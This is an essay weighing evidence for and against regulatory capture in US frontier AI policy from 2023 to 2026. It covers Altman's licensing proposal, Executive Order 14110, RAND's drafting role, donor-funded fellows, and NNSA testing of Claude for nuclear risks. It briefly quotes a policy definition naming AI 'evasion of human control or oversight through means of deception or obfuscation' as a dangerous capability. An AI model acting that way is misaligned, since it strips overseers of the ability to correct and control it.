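# Frontier AI developers, national-security agencies and US AI policy: the evidence for and against regulatory capture

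## What regulatory capture means and what would show it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers the public rules that govern it towards its private interest and away from the public's. Since 2023, critics with quite different politics have alleged it in US policy on advanced artificial intelligence. They accuse the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta, which owns Facebook; and Elon Musk's xAI. These frontier developers and their investors lobby Congress and state legislatures, put money into elections, advise officials on technical questions and sell their models to the armed forces. Some have asked the government to regulate them, some have fought regulation, and a few have done both.

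The White House sets direction through executive orders, which bind federal agencies without a vote in Congress. The Commerce Department administers most export controls, the legal limits on giving goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The Pentagon (the defence department) buys AI for military use. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the same department, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has the expertise to judge whether a model could help someone build one. Not all of this work is regulation in the ordinary sense. The Pentagon in particular is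 a customer, which makes it harder to apply the theory of regulatory capture, since economists developed it with airlines, truckers and oil refiners in mind.

### From Stigler to a stricter definition

That theory owes most to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. An industry can profit from the state's power to coerce through subsidies, limits on the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Stigler thought an industry would usually prefer limits on entry to cash subsidies, because subsidies would attract new rivals to share them. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George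 J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

One of Stigler's cases bears closely on AI, because the official reason was national defence. Quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion or more a year, and their defenders said that the country needed a domestic supply in case of war. Stigler replied that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, since the treasury would have kept the profits that the quotas gave to refiners. This is a good kind of argument because it compares the rule with another that would have met the stated aim and identifies who benefits from the difference, though it does not show that the officials disbelieved their own reason. The case also suggests that regulation does not always favour big firms. The smallest refiners received quotas worth 11.4% of their daily input and the largest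 only 3.8%, which Stigler linked to small firms having more weight in politics than in the market.

Stigler also claimed that scholars should infer a law's true purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), and I think readers of AI policy debates should see why.

 

Every rule moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners always succeeds, and a method that always finds capture cannot detect it. Carpenter and Moss define capture as a process in which regulation is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. To prove it, a critic has to do three things:

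- state a view of the public interest specific enough for someone to refute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry
- show that the industry meant to cause the shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Few famous examples of regulatory capture pass this test. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission because he expected the commission to come to share "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records only a prediction by an interested observer, not anything the commission did.

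Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, reviewed the theory and evidence between those two landmarks. The models he covered include bribery, revolving doors (officials who move to jobs in the industry, and back), lobbying that works by supplying information, and coercive pressure. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* draws on his work for a looser definition, in which firms influence and manipulate the authorities that are supposed to supervise them. Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce", and Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* (2014), thought he was still broadly right.

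### Strong, weak and corrosive capture

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter write *B* for the benefits of a rule, *K* for its costs, *C* for the loss that capture causes, and η for the smallest net benefit that makes a rule worth having. Suppose that the rule would be worth having without capture. Capture is strong if it reverses that verdict:

*B* − *K* − *C* < η

Capture is weak if *C* stays below the critical value *B* − (η + *K*). For example, if a hypothetical testing rule brings benefits of $100 million and costs $40 million, and η is zero, the critical value is $60 million. If lobbying weakens the tests and destroys $25 million of the benefit, the public still gains $35 million, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If lobbying destroys $70 million, the public would do better with no rule or a new one. Even a rule written entirely by a company could do more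 good than harm, because the test is the rule's effect on public welfare rather than industry's control over the drafting.

Stigler worried about firms that acquire regulation, but Carpenter and Moss think "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened, left unenforced or removed, has been the more common problem in recent decades. They name preemption, a federal measure that overrides state laws on the same subject, as a favourite tool of officials under George W. Bush. They add, in a qualification that matters for AI, that deregulation by an elected legislature is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency, because voters can pass judgment on it.

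### Influence without bribes

Officials can come to share an industry's view without wanting anything from the industry. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes how the volume of material companies submit can cause this. A US agency that writes a rule must consider every comment it receives, and commenters don't have to be brief. Well-funded companies send letters, studies, follow-up memoranda and petitions. Agency staff struggle to keep up, poorer groups drop out, and those who remain shape the result. Wagner argues that this can happen even when officials are determined to resist and the dominant companies have no plan to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss, by contrast, require intent before they call something capture. Their stricter definition is better for judging an accusation, though the public may lose just as much when the influence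 is unintended.

Engstrom (2013) calls cultural capture a "creeping colonization of ideas". Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up a new consumer protection bureau. When a company executive mistook an employee of the institution's regular federal regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

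One would expect AI engineers and the security officials who work beside them on secret projects to influence each other in a similar way. But Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody can show that cultural capture decided an outcome, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. He also warns against inferring capture from a disaster, since a sound policy can turn out badly.

An industry's self-interest and a sincere public cause can also favor the same rule. Bruce Yandle went to work for a federal economic council in 1976, expecting to teach regulators about the cost of their rules. He found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that he would get rid of them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on principle, and bootleggers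 support them because they sell more liquor when the bars are shut.

The Baptist's argument for a rule can be right even if the bootlegger profits from it. An essay in ProMarket, the University of Chicago's online publication on competition and regulation, argues that demand for a rule often begins with a real public concern, which special interests then exploit. In AI, the same executive can both fear the technology and make money from it, so motive tells us little about whether a rule is a product of capture. A more useful test, which Stigler applied to the oil quotas, is whether a rule has features that help the company but do nothing for the rule's stated purpose.

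### A worked example of raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. For example, a hypothetical safety rule that cost every AI developer $20 million a year, whatever its size, would burden small developers more than large ones.

| Yearly revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Cost if firms under $500 million are exempt |
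|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 2% |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $10 million | 200% | 0 |

Without the exemption, the rule would barely affect the largest firm but would put the smallest out of business. Real rules have had milder effects of this sort. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large companies can afford the requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit. Peltzman argues that a rule can do good on balance and still reduce competition.

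The arithmetic gives less support to the idea of a deliberate plot against small firms. Suppose the $60 billion firm keeps half of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would then need $40 million a year in new sales to recover the cost of the rule, but the small firm has only $10 million in sales to lose. Using the rule to shut out competitors would be profitable only if it kept out many small firms, or a few that would have grown large.

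The exemption protects the smallest firms but shifts the heaviest burden to those just above the revenue threshold. A company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $500 million takes on a $20 million cost. The strength of the fixed-cost objection, which the investor David Sacks pressed against developers' proposals in late 2026, therefore depends heavily on where legislators set the threshold. It also depends on how fixed the cost is, since a firm with more models and users usually has more to test.

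A rule can also use a technical threshold instead of revenue to decide which developers it covers, and Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many proposals do. Because the frontier moves quickly, a fixed threshold will later cover many more models, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. Ball also describes a problem that a revenue exemption would not fully solve. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and can often remove its safeguards cheaply. If a rule made the developer guarantee those safeguards, the developer could not comply however much it spent.

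### Three accusations under one name

The barrier thesis holds that leading developers use safety warnings to win rules that smaller or open rivals cannot afford to follow. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes the general argument that a few large companies have much at stake in a technology law, while its costs are spread thinly across everyone else, so the companies end up shaping the rules meant to constrain them. This argument is a reason to expect capture, but each alleged instance still needs its own evidence.

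The weak-rules thesis, which is nearly the opposite, is that developers and investors use their influence to block, dilute or preempt binding rules. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be corrosive capture.

According to the security-alliance thesis, developers and security agencies shape policy to suit each other, at the expense of public oversight. Stigler's account of an industry acquiring favours from the state only partly fits this exchange, because the officials also want something, such as early access to a powerful model.

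| Thesis | What developers would seek | Who would lose | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Costly duties or licences, with few exemptions | Smaller firms, open-weight developers and their customers | Leading developers support exemptions for small firms, or new rivals keep arriving under the rule |
| Weak rules | Voluntary promises, delay, preemption with little in its place | People whom the rules would have protected | Developers spend money to pass binding duties on themselves |
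| Security alliance | Contracts, private testing, secrecy about terms | Congress and the public, who cannot check the decisions | Agencies publish the terms and results, or restrict developers against their will |

These predictions conflict, which critics often overlook. If a critic treats both a developer's support for a strict bill and its opposition to the same bill as capture, nothing the developer does could count as evidence against it. Different companies can fit different theses, and one company can change sides. A federal law that preempts state laws fits the weak-rules thesis if it puts little in their place, and the barrier thesis if it substitutes an expensive licence, so the classification depends on the bill's terms. A dispute between an agency and one developer does not by itself refute the security-alliance thesis, since another developer may take over the work.

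### Five tests for each episode

Carpenter and Moss's standard translates into five questions that one can put to any episode in AI policy.

1. Access: do records show that the company met, advised, hired or funded the people who made the decision?
2. Request: did the company ask for this policy before officials adopted it?
3. Change: did policy then move in the direction of the request?
4. Gain and loss: did the company gain privately while the public lost?
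5. Alternative: is there a plausible account of what officials would have done without the company's efforts, and does it differ from what they did?

Industry's access to officials is the easiest evidence of capture to document, but also the weakest. Officials who oversee a complicated technology need information that only the industry has. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that decisions in such fields can appear to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest. Relying on industry is sometimes better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality* goes further, with a formal model in which companies produce more information because they hope to win officials over, and some of that information improves the rules.

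Spending has a similar weakness as evidence. A company may give money to politicians who already agree with it, or spend heavily and lose. A large budget therefore shows that the company wanted something, but not that the money changed a decision.

A regulator's decision can benefit an industry without being the result of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competitors. Scholars long treated this as a classic case of capture, but David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision, so the commission would very probably have made it without any pressure.

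Public loss will be the hardest test to apply to AI, because informed people disagree about how dangerous the models are. Critics who think the danger is small will see a costly testing rule as a favor to incumbents, while those who think it is great will see repealing the rule as a favor to the same companies. The best available approach is to state the standard used in each case, starting with the purpose officials gave, and to ask whether another policy would have served that purpose with less burden on everyone except the company.

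Intent is nearly as difficult to show. A public letter can show what a company wanted, but seldom that the company knew this would harm the public. Internal documents would be better evidence, but they rarely come out. Recent research on AI capture relies on interviews and coded news reports, which are better evidence of how influence looked than of what would have happened without it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases. They prefer that error because they think false diagnoses are far more common. Their preference is easier to defend for a rule that an agency makes in public, with written comments on file, than for a classified contract. When the government keeps the records secret, finding no request is weak evidence that nobody made one.

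## 2023: licensing proposals and the first federal rules on frontier risk

At the start of 2023, federal policy on AI dealt mostly with discrimination, privacy and unreliable automated decisions. By November, President Biden had ordered companies that trained very large models to report to the government, because such models might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. OpenAI had asked for regulation of what became known as frontier risk. But the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that has worked for the Pentagon for 75 years, influenced the version the White House adopted at least as much as OpenAI did.

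### Altman's proposal to license powerful models

Testifying to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). When Senator John Kennedy later asked the witnesses what rules they would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and audits by independent experts. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that the agency could be American or global.

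The effect of a licensing rule depended largely on its threshold. Altman told senators that they could base it on the computing power a developer used, but that he preferred to base it on what a model could do, according to The Washington Times (2023). Computing power is easier to measure. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him to name the capabilities that worried him, he was reluctant at first, then mentioned manipulating people and helping to create new biological agents. He also said that a new law should not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models, researchers" working at a smaller scale. He said the licence was for future systems, not for what existing models could do.

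A licensing rule could have helped OpenAI against its rivals if it required what the company already did. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, had brought in outside experts to look for dangerous uses, and shared the parameters of its strongest models only with its partner Microsoft. Requiring these practices would have added little to OpenAI's costs, while a newcomer with an equally strong model would have had to set them all up. This is a plausible case of raising rivals' costs, but a company that sincerely thought testing necessary would also test its own models and recommend that everyone else do the same.

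Jason Matheny, RAND's president, called for a licensing regime in the Senate before OpenAI did, at an Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 19 April that FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) covered. Before Altman spoke at the May hearing, its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, opened by proposing that companies test their systems, disclose known risks and give independent researchers access.

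The industry was also divided. IBM's Christina Montgomery, sitting beside Altman, urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than "the technology itself". That would have suited IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, just as a licence might have suited OpenAI. The third witness at the hearing, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, supported a new agency but warned senators that heavy regulatory burdens could keep out small companies and achieve nothing else.

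In September Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley published an outline for a law under which an independent body would license developers of the most advanced models. Congress never passed such a law, and no other licensing proposal came closer to enactment.

### Voluntary commitments and the definition of frontier AI

The White House moved faster by asking companies for commitments. On 21 July 2023 it announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed, and eight more companies joined in September. The commitments included internal and external testing of models before release, sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, protecting unreleased model parameters from theft, and developing ways to mark AI-generated content.

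The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so the companies could go on selling GPT-4 and Claude 2 as before. Nobody could fine a company for breaking a commitment. Under the weak-rules thesis, this looks like a good deal for the developers, who got a public endorsement from the president in exchange for practices that some of them already followed. But under the text, the commitments would last only until regulation on the same subjects took effect, and the White House was already preparing an executive order.

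A paper published the same month gave officials something closer to a theory. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. They argued that such models are hard to regulate in the ordinary way because:

- dangerous abilities can appear without warning, and developers may not notice them
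- a developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in wide use
- a model can spread quickly, through open release or theft, beyond anyone's control

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" proposed standards for developers, a duty to register and report, and some means of enforcement. Enforcement options ranged from voluntary certification, which the paper described as insufficient alone, to a licence requirement for releasing a frontier model and possibly for building one. The paper warned against overregulation and acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

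Seven of the 24 authors, including three of the six who led the work, gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation. Others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note on the first page, being listed as an author did not mean endorsing every claim, or that an author's employer endorsed any. That is a fair reason not to call the paper an industry position, but employees of the companies facing regulation still helped define what the regulation would cover.

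### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The long order covered subjects as varied as visas and watermarks, but only section 4.2 put new duties on frontier developers (Federal Register, 2023). Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Biden used to demand information from companies. A Mercatus Center paper describes the Act as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

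The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly its term for a frontier model. A company had to report its training plans, who held the model's parameters and how it protected them, and the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until the government issued testing guidance, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication.

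Commerce was to decide which models counted and to revise the criteria regularly. In the meantime the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. To see how large that is, suppose that an advanced chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Then

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $139 million

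and 10,000 such chips would need about 290 days. A company that could afford this could certainly afford to write a report. RAND's Jeff Alstott told senators in September 2023 that 10²⁶ was several times larger than any system yet made, so on the day that Biden signed the order it covered no existing general-purpose model at all.

The order set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, an exception that its critics seldom discussed. On the same assumptions, that much computing would cost about $139,000, which a small company or a university laboratory could afford. In this field the order did cover small developers, but not ones that competed with ChatGPT.

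Section 4.2 did not require a licence or let the government stop a release. For open-weight models, whose developers had the most to fear from licensing, section 4.6 only required the Commerce Department to consult the public and write a report on risks and benefits.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It had lasted less than 15 months. Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalized it.

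### Where the order's ideas came from

RAND has the clearest paper trail. On 19 April 2023, Matheny proposed in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. This was six months before the order and almost a month before Altman testified. In June, he gave the threshold for training runs in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) as 10²⁶ operations, the same number Biden adopted. He also said many AI firms wanted government oversight because "It's good for business." He meant that it would build consumers' trust, as safety rules had done for American aviation and medicines, not that it would keep out competitors.

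Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff, besides testifying, had given the White House substantial written drafts for the executive order, particularly for section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny that the committee published (Senate Commerce Committee 2024). He charged that the order "captures all six" recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate, and that it would protect established AI companies. The letter is partisan, and much of it accuses the administration of planning to censor speech, but readers can check the claim about the six recommendations by comparing the order with *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott 2023).

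| Alstott's proposal, September 2023 | Section 4 of the order, October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters of over 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who runs very large jobs | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second; proposed identity checks cover foreign customers only |
| Developers of models over 10²⁶ operations must protect them from theft | Developers report what protection they have |
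| Independent assessment before training and before release, with unsafe models held back | Developers report their own test results; nobody can hold a model back |
| A safe harbour for companies and government to share safety problems | No equivalent |
| Sellers of synthetic genes and gene-making machines must know their customers | A framework to encourage screening by gene sellers, with a duty on federally funded researchers to use sellers who follow it |
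| Sellers must screen genetic material over a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework, with no length set |

Cruz was right that the order covered most of Alstott's subjects, but wrong to imply that it adopted Alstott's policies, because the White House removed nearly everything that would have constrained a large developer. Even the order's cluster threshold, 10²⁰ operations a second, was looser. It works out to 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's figure, if each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, which was about the peak for the best chips of 2023 at ordinary precision. If RAND was working for incumbents that wanted a barrier, the order left out most of it.

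RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND exists to research critical topics and share its work, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Cruz's letter quotes a spokesman as also describing the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. In these replies, RAND denied that its part in the drafting was improper but did not deny taking part. Advising the government is indeed RAND's purpose.

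The developers' own contribution is harder to establish. Anderljung and colleagues had listed "Evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation" as a dangerous capability. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, published three months later, includes "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Both texts also list offensive hacking and enabling non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons. The order's definition omits the paper's remaining example, personalised disinformation. Wording this close is unlikely to be a coincidence, but both texts may have drawn on an earlier one, and the similarity to a public paper with 24 authors does not show that any company supplied the language. For the threshold, the White House chose the measure that Altman had liked less.

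### Philanthropy-funded fellows and their critics

Critics also suspected the donors behind these experts. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. In October 2023 Politico reported that the foundation was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to a summary of the findings, the three senators closest to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had such a fellow, as did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*).

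The fellows' critics in Politico's report feared that attention to long-term dangers would distract Congress from immediate rules that would constrain companies, which is a version of the weak-rules thesis. Cruz instead accused the same network of advancing an "anti-competitive agenda", which is the barrier thesis. Both criticisms could be right about different fellows, but neither Cruz nor the other critics identified a clause that a fellow had written or a vote that one had changed. The chain of influence is nearest to complete in Blumenthal's office, since OpenAI's chief executive proposed licences, a former OpenAI employee advised the senator, and the senator then proposed licences. But Blumenthal had sought strict rules for technology companies long before, and Hawley put his name to the same outline.

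The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, who had worked for OpenAI as a contractor for a few months, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Horizon took no policy positions, left the agenda to fellows and their hosts, and refused money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes. He responded to the charge of a revolving door by saying that some former employees of AI companies were quite critical of them because of what they had seen inside. Most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, far less than they could have earned in industry. He argued more generally that a government without its own experts has to depend on companies.

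This is a serious answer, but a donor that can choose which kind of expert reaches Washington does not need to instruct anyone. The alternative to these fellows, however, might have been less knowledgeable staff or better-informed company lobbyists.

RAND's funding raises a similar problem. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records gifts of $5.5 million in April 2023 and $10.5 million in October, the month of the order. Matheny could spend both at his discretion. He also sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help choose the company's directors but hold no shares in it. Anthropic has said that he left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, so Cruz's letter was out of date in calling him a current member. But he was a member while RAND was advising on the order, which is the most awkward fact in the episode. However,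 he was already proposing the reporting rule in April, before the trust was public, and he had spent years in intelligence research and at the White House.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) added an earlier case, based on records the Washington Examiner had obtained. While serving in the Biden White House, Matheny had hired Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded and Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan helped craft the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying his salary under a law for lending outside experts to the government, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers rather than the donor bore the cost. Buchanan replied that he had complied with all legal and ethics rules, had answered only to Biden and senior White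 House staff, and had been hired under an authority that Trump had also used. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

### A study of the Senate hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined senators' remarks for signs that companies had shaped how senators thought about AI. The study covered the six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages of one to six lines into themes, and looked for ideas that industry witnesses introduced and senators repeated.

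Leach found three such ideas. The first was that AI would bring tremendous benefits. Altman said his company's systems might one day help cure cancer but could not yet do so. At the next hearing, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses" such as curing cancer, without that qualification. The second idea was that nobody could stop AI. A witness from the chipmaker Nvidia and Senator Cory Booker both spoke of a genie that would not go back in the bottle, and Blumenthal said a pause was not going to happen. The third, which Leach calls AI nationalism, was that American companies were defending American values against China, so heavy regulation would be un-American. In Leach's view, these ideas drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as scams and pollution.

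The loss of Altman's caveat is good evidence because it shows a legislator repeating a company's claim in a stronger form. The other evidence is weaker. Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and puts industry's share at ten of sixteen, but the study's own list has 21 names, and only eight are labeled solely as technology industry. Three of those eight ran small companies working on AI-generated voices and deepfakes. Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and the Nvidia witness did not appear until the third, so the senator cannot have borrowed it from him in that instance.

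Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal would consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But the two men had proposed a licence that an agency could revoke, which would do both. The study shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar terms, but not that the executives had persuaded the senators.

### The barrier charge of 2023

The most prominent critics of the licensing idea were people who built AI or invested in it. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. His Baptists were people who sincerely feared the technology, and his bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from a government-approved cartel that would protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

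Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and taught Altman at Stanford, made the accusation more bluntly in October. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models, and that lobbyists were using that fear to argue for burdensome licences. The same week, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. If they succeeded, he wrote, "a small number of companies will control AI". Hassabis publicly disagreed.

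These critics had interests too. Meta was giving away its Llama models and would have suffered under a rule that made open release difficult, and Andreessen and Ng both invested in start-ups. Their argument could still be right despite those interests, as could Altman's despite OpenAI's.

In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation, TIME complicated the charge by publishing documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI Act. In a paper sent to EU officials in September 2022, the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and that the law should not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way, though it put some duties on their makers. OpenAI replied that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's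 goal of safe AI. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, so OpenAI's own effect is uncertain.

The report is better evidence of a consistent preference than of hypocrisy, which many readers thought it proved. OpenAI resisted heavy duties in Brussels on the products it was selling, while asking Washington for heavy duties on models that did not exist yet. A company that mainly wanted to burden its current competitors would have been more eager for rules on current models. The pattern fits the weak-rules thesis better than the barrier thesis, though it also fits an honest belief that GPT-3 was harmless and that its successors might not be.

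Defenders of frontier regulation could answer the claim that companies had invented the danger by pointing to warnings from researchers outside those companies. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's best-known AI researchers, worked at universities. They had signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which would have halted OpenAI's next product. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the risks. Their warnings make it very unlikely that the fear was a marketing device. Companies could still have exploited it, and Andreessen's version of the charge already assumed that the "Baptists" who called for regulation were sincere.

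The exemption for small firms is a good reply to the claim that licensing would have been a barrier to start-ups building apps, since neither Altman's proposed licence nor a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have affected them. But it does little to answer the concern about competition at the frontier. A company that hoped to overtake OpenAI would have had to cross the threshold and ask permission, and so would Meta if it wanted to give away a model of that strength. The effect on competition would therefore have depended on how an agency treated frontier challengers and open-weight releases, and Congress never created the agency.

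When Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, he no longer called for a licensing agency and instead asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had more serious competitors by then than in 2023, including xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, so it had more to gain from a barrier to entry. His change of position is evidence against the idea that he had proposed licensing mainly to keep out rivals, although he may have judged that he could not get it with Trump in the White House.

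## 2023 to 2026: testing agreements, defence contracts and hires

The Pentagon was paying AI developers years before Altman asked senators to license them. In 2017 it began Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, and hired Google to help. Thousands of Google employees protested, and in June 2018 the company said it would let the contract lapse. It also promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in February 2025. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on AI. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it, and Robert Work, the defence official who had launched Maven, was vice-chair. Its other members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Its final report, in 2021, urged the government to spend $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research by 2026. People whose companies stood to gain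 were therefore already writing official advice on AI and security before ChatGPT existed.

Since 2023 frontier developers have given security agencies models to test, sold them models to use and hired their former officials. Tests and sales are different kinds of evidence about regulatory capture, because a sale earns the developer money, while a test can cost it money and embarrass it. Critics often describe the tests, sales and hires as one alliance.

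### Testing Claude for nuclear secrets

Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming successive Claude models. A company can't easily run this kind of test alone, because the information needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous is secret. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, the NNSA ran the tests in a Top Secret part of Amazon's cloud that the Energy Department already used.

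According to Anthropic, the NNSA next gave the company a list of signs that distinguish work on a bomb from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Officials had written the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmless or worrying. Because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic wouldn't share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

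These figures imply that most of the test prompts were harmful. If *p* is the harmful share, the classifier's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed:

1 − 0.052*p* = 0.962, so *p* ≈ 0.73

Very few conversations with real users are worrying. If the figure were one in 100,000, and the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 1,000, it would raise about a hundred false alarms for every real case. A test of a few hundred prompts would probably not reveal that error rate. Anthropic did see false alarms once it switched the classifier on, mostly from people discussing news from the Middle East, and handled them by reviewing flagged conversations in groups. The classifier also caught some of the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

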